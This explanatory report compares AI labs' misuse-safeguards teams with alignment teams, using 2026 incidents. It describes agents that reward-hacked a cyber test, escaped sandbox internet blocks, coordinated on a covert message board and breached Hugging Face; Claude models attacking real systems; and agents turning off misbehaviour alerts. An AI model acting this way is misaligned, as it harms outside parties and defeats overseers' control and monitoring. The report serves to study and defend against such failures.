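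Verified access has grown alongside these limits. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that lets approved developers use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, to build defences against pandemics. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announced access for selected American and allied government partners. One of the first developers screens orders for synthetic DNA so that laboratories can refuse dangerous ones.

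Anthropic has done something similar in cybersecurity. Its classifiers restrict activities that both attackers and defenders do, such as looking for software flaws, but professionals can apply for permission through a Cyber Verification Program. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of partners its Mythos Preview model for defensive work, then added more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic later announced that it would expand the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

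The most serious threshold decision so far concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it had taken the same approach to biology the year before. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

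OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger. Even the highest threshold sets conditions for a release but doesn't necessarily prevent it, so much depends on whether the company is right that its safeguards are good enough.

An incident also influenced this decision, so cybersecurity is a less clear exception to the platforms' way of working than biology is. In July another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for more urgent work on safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun to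 rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

Safeguards against misuse can also disrupt ordinary users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for an attack and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but when software uses the model through the API, the task stops.

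## Which risks fall to safeguards teams and which to alignment teams

Labs have mostly given safeguards teams the cases where a person uses a model to do harm, whether by running a romance scam or trying to make a biological weapon. When the model itself is the source of the harm, the work usually goes to an alignment team. The table describes typical teams of each kind, but many people and projects fall in between.

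| | Safeguards team | Alignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A person who wants to do harm or get round the rules | Often nobody |
| What staff examine | An account and its conversations | A model and its training |
| Evidence | What a user asked for and did | How a model acts across many controlled runs |
| Success | Less abuse, with few innocent users blocked | Less bad behaviour in tests that stand in for real use |
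| Speed | Seconds for a filter, days or weeks for an investigation | Days to months, usually tied to training or a release |
| Staff | Trust and safety, security, policy, engineering | Mostly machine-learning research |

People who break a lab's rules adapt when a filter stops them, so a safeguards team has to keep adapting too. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and detection methods based on how people use Claude. An alignment team may have no adversary. One project on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* searches for types of question that reliably bring out failures of a model's "character", and the person asking may mean no harm. But a model can come to resemble an adversary. Anthropic built a classifier to catch bad behaviour during training, but had to modify it so that training wouldn't reward Claude for evading it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment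 and security efforts* (2026).

An investigator on a safeguards team starts with an account and tries to find out who is behind it, while an alignment researcher studies a model and can run it again. In a method Anthropic calls resampling, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. Safeguards investigators can't rerun a person's actions this way, so they can't test whether a warning would have stopped a particular scammer.

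Researchers need such experiments because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, whereas a scammer's instructions to a chatbot often reveal what he wants. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed several break-ins by Claude largely to operational mistakes, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. After resampling and other tests, the company concluded that this reasoning had been biased and that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

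Both teams find success hard to measure. A safeguards team can estimate the prevalence of abuse, but it can't count the abuse it never noticed. An alignment team can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test without knowing whether the test resembles real use. In a simulated version of one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so the improvement might not carry over to real systems. Anthropic has also described evaluations such as Petri, its automated tool for testing models, as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

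A chatbot filter has to work while the user waits, whereas alignment work usually follows the training schedule. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic threw away three days of training after noticing that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. Reviews after an incident take longer. Anthropic has an agreement with METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate the break-ins independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

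The evidence on where staff come from is the most limited. Anthropic's job advertisements for enforcement roles favour trust and safety experience, but they don't cover alignment jobs. The nearest evidence on researchers is that Anthropic planned to run some of its Safeguards Research Team's projects through MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. At least one prominent recruit to Anthropic's alignment team was already known for writing policy for models.

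### Harms with no rule-breaker

Safeguards teams adopted social media platforms' practice of building each case around a user who may have broken a rule. If nobody has broken a rule, they have no case to open, even when someone is getting hurt.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Suppose a man describes his restaurant plan to a chatbot every evening, and it praises the plan each time until he remortgages his house. He hasn't broken the usage policy, and a classifier wouldn't flag any single reply. The harm to him resembles what safeguards teams handle, but it comes from how the company trained the model. If the people who judge answers during training prefer answers that agree with them, training will strengthen the tendency. Willner's point that alignment shares moderation's sorting problem doesn't help much here, because the judges could sort answers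 with perfect consistency and the model could still learn to flatter.

Emotional reliance is also both a harm to users and a model behaviour, and OpenAI gave at least part of the work on it to researchers. Andrea Vallone spent three years at the company, where she founded the Model Policy research team and led the work on how models should respond to signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. In January 2026 she moved to Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that she would work under Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024.

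Model policy, the focus of Vallone's old team, differs from trust and safety work because it tells the model how to behave, while a usage policy tells customers what they may do. Vallone also developed training processes for rule-based rewards, which turn a written rule into a score for the model's answers during training (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). The skill of writing precise rules carries over from the platforms, but the rules now apply to the company's own product.

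Vallone wrote that the question of emotional reliance had "almost no established precedents". She seems to be right about the narrower question of how to reply to a vulnerable user. Platforms had dealt with vulnerable users for years, but mostly by deciding what to do with their posts, and they didn't have to write replies.

One person's move can't establish how Anthropic divides work on users' well-being, and the company has also advertised for an enforcement manager to handle such cases. Dividing the work by remedy is reasonable, since enforcement staff can respond to a person in trouble today and researchers can change how the next model answers. But the staff who see distressed users don't control the training. Neither group might ever open a case on a pattern of slight unhappiness across thousands of conversations.

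Bad behaviour by a model can also go unnoticed in a case of ordinary misuse. Anthropic could ban the studio behind the fake dating apps, but that did not fix Claude's behaviour in the sessions where it had identified the harm to users in its reasoning and continued anyway.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems before it decides what protections they need. In the summer of 2026 it was running one such test, ExploitGym, on several models, mainly a research model it never meant to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to exploit a software flaw to recover a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off the filters that stop customers from doing this, to measure the models' full ability.

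According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on a server meant only for downloading software. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By late May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet, even though OpenAI had blocked access to it.

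Several people at OpenAI saw parts of this. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. Security staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The leaders of that response didn't realize that agents had been working together. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access and a new message board.

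Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to the test broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found on the public internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its agents until 20 July, after an alert about its own network.

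The agents were reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they found it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face.

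Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents were involved. He wrote that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. But some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join in.

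### Why a ban doesn't help

Closing an account is meant to stop an outsider from using it. In July the problem was OpenAI's own models, which employees had started as part of their jobs. The agents had accounts of a sort, which OpenAI closed, but they were back on the internet within three days after it revoked their credentials on 5 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders on 20 July removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

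Platforms see the same pattern when spammers return after a ban. OpenAI had a stronger remedy than any platform because it controlled the models that kept returning. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work involving that family of research models and locked away their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

That dealt with one family of models, but on 19 July, agents running on a different research model had used material left by the earlier agents to regain control of the same server. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI had to change how it trains its models as well as how it contains them. It is expanding the use of graders that score how an agent completes a task and reward it for stopping when the task is impossible. It is also teaching agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, since one agent had set aside its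 doubts about attacking Hugging Face after another agent posted "GO".

Security staff handled the first alerts. The company then brought in teams from across its business, along with the security firm CrowdStrike and researchers from METR and Redwood. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can require alignment, safety, security and post-training staff (who shape a model's behaviour after its basic training). OpenAI doesn't specify whether "safety" includes people who work on misuse.

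OpenAI's failure may have been partly ordinary bad communication. Unclear responsibility also seems to have played a part, since the company's new procedures define when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company missed several chances to act.

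A platform integrity investigator would have found the message board partly familiar. Supposedly separate agents were coordinating through a channel the operator hadn't provided, much as supposedly separate accounts coordinate in an influence operation. But the agents weren't hiding who ran them, and nobody had set them up to deceive the public. Methods for spotting coordination might transfer to this problem better than account closures do.

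The investigation later became part of a dispute inside OpenAI. In early October the company fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that it remained committed to outside evaluators. Neither side has published enough to show which account is right.

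### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, which it announced on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those but found nothing else as serious. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage method for misuse in biology.

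In all four cases, Anthropic had given Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to retrieve information that a tester has hidden on a target machine. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment still had an open connection.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It kept calling the internet a simulation despite strong evidence |
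| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | It stopped once it realised they were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

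Anthropic's classification of the incidents affected which staff had the most work to do in response. An operational failure calls for a better sandbox, while misalignment calls for changes to training. Resampling moved Anthropic towards seeing the incidents as misalignment, especially for Mythos 5. That model still took offensive actions when researchers made it less plausible that it was in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence against this was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to correct, because clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

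Anthropic also found in tests that the cyber classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5, which are meant to stop customers from launching attacks, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. A filter can block a dangerous action whether a person or a model is behind it, so tools built against misuse can also work against misalignment if a lab leaves them on.

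OpenAI found something similar in a test it designed after the breach. Its models could try to compromise infrastructure more than a hundred times less often when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. That is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing how this incident happened.

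Both companies used their best protections for customers but not for tests, so detection was slow. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's announcement. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

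### Where the two kinds of work meet

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team is the clearest attempt to combine work on misuse and misalignment. It started in 2025 with ten researchers and works closely with the larger Safeguards organisation. Anthropic expected this collaboration to help the researchers find early signs of misalignment and quickly learn whether their methods worked. Someone who studies real traffic may notice a model misbehaving in a way that nobody had thought to test.

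In Anthropic's experiments, a fault in training led a model to give answers that weapons filters exist to block, which is another reason to study misuse and misalignment together. Researchers deliberately trained the model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that previous models had cheated on or could have cheated on. The resulting model would do potentially harmful things to get a high score, including giving advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

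Anthropic's large temporary reassignment of staff is weaker evidence of convergence. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented the reassignment in September alongside the response to the break-ins, but Anthropic dates it to early April, before the company knew of them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. The reassignment shows that model researchers can do safeguards work, but its main purpose was to protect Anthropic's own systems.

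Alignment staff have also run into review backlogs and reviewer errors much like those in content moderation, though these did not involve users breaking rules. Anthropic automatically checks its training tasks for flaws that would let a model cheat, and people review the tasks these checks flag. By spring 2026, new tasks were arriving faster than staff could review them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and found problems in over 10% of the tasks then in use. It later learned that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

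OpenAI's alerts have brought safeguards and alignment work closer together. The company now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious alerts go to both researchers and security engineers, at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the work. Enforcement against customers usually reverses this burden of proof, because a company needs to find a violation before it closes an account. Pausing an experiment over a false alarm does much less harm than shutting out an innocent customer.

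OpenAI had already changed its structure when the breach came to light. On 11 July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The merger might bring alignment closer to model training, but it isn't evidence that misuse enforcement moved too.

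The new monitoring soon had a problem that platforms didn't have with their own software, because AI agents could interfere with it. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system for flagging misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). The company had said in August that it was building tools to halt tests across the company, and on 9 November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

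### The co-authorship study

Roytburg and Miller measured a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Ethics here means work on present harms such as bias, and on who is accountable for them. The researchers collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

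Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. A score of 1 counted as purely safety, 0 as purely ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored authors in a similar way and linked those who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined people from the same group, which was very unlikely to be chance. With groups of these sizes, choosing co-authors at random would give about 50%.

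The study probably calculated the 83.1% figure by either leaving out researchers with mixed scores, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in this network, or assigning each of them to one side. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. If there were only these two groups, then for every 100 links between two safety authors there would be about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the groups. That puts 177 of 213 links within a group, which is 83.1%. If the study left out the mixed authors, the figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

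Roytburg and Miller's study doesn't measure the division between safeguards and alignment teams. Research on stopping jailbreaks and research on deceptive models would probably both count as safety, so the two teams would be on the same side. The study also excluded preprints that had not appeared at a conference, while labs publish much of their work on misuse in company posts, and many enforcement analysts publish no papers. The study is reasonable evidence that people who worry about different harms from AI tend not to write papers together, but testing the division inside labs would require sorting staff by whether they work on misuse or misalignment.

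### Other explanations for the division

The 2018 report on malicious use had already distinguished intended from unintended harm, so recruits from social media platforms can at most have reinforced the division between safeguards and alignment teams. After years of looking for abusive users, they may have left misbehaving models to others.

Differences in skill would have produced much the same division between safeguards and alignment teams. Tracing a scam to a compound in Cambodia and changing how a model responds to an impossible task take different training, and few people can do both. But skills explain the division between investigators and researchers better than the division between misuse and misalignment, because researchers also work on misuse. Machine-learning researchers built Anthropic's weapons filters, and the company moved model researchers onto safeguards work for part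 of 2026.

The 2026 breaches help show whether labs left internal tests unprotected because of habits inherited from social media platforms or because they put protections where customers are. If platform habits had been the cause, the tools that came from alignment research should have covered the internal tests even when the misuse filters didn't, but those tools missed them too. OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the evaluations from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's security programme had the same gap, and it was worst in tests run by outside partners. Staff with quite different backgrounds had overlooked the same place, so the focus on customers seems the better explanation.

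Misuse also leads to complaints from victims, lost customers and police inquiries. Until 2026, misaligned models had caused few publicly known injuries to outsiders, so alignment teams had few incidents to handle day to day. After another company became a victim, OpenAI took less than six weeks to announce round-the-clock alerts, severity levels and rules on who can stop a test. This did not require hiring a veteran of social media platforms, and the new procedures draw at least as much on computer security as on content moderation. The speed of the change suggests that much of the earlier difference between the teams arose because alignment teams had no urgent cases.

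The inheritance from trust and safety explains more about how labs handled sycophancy and emotional reliance. These harms had users, victims and product exposure from the start, so if simpler causes had decided the split between teams, safeguards teams would probably have taken them up early. But the harms didn't fit a system built around users who break rules, and OpenAI made its main changes on emotional reliance only after parents had sued. A difference in skills could also explain this, because the lasting remedy is to change how the model answers, which is the job of the people who train it.
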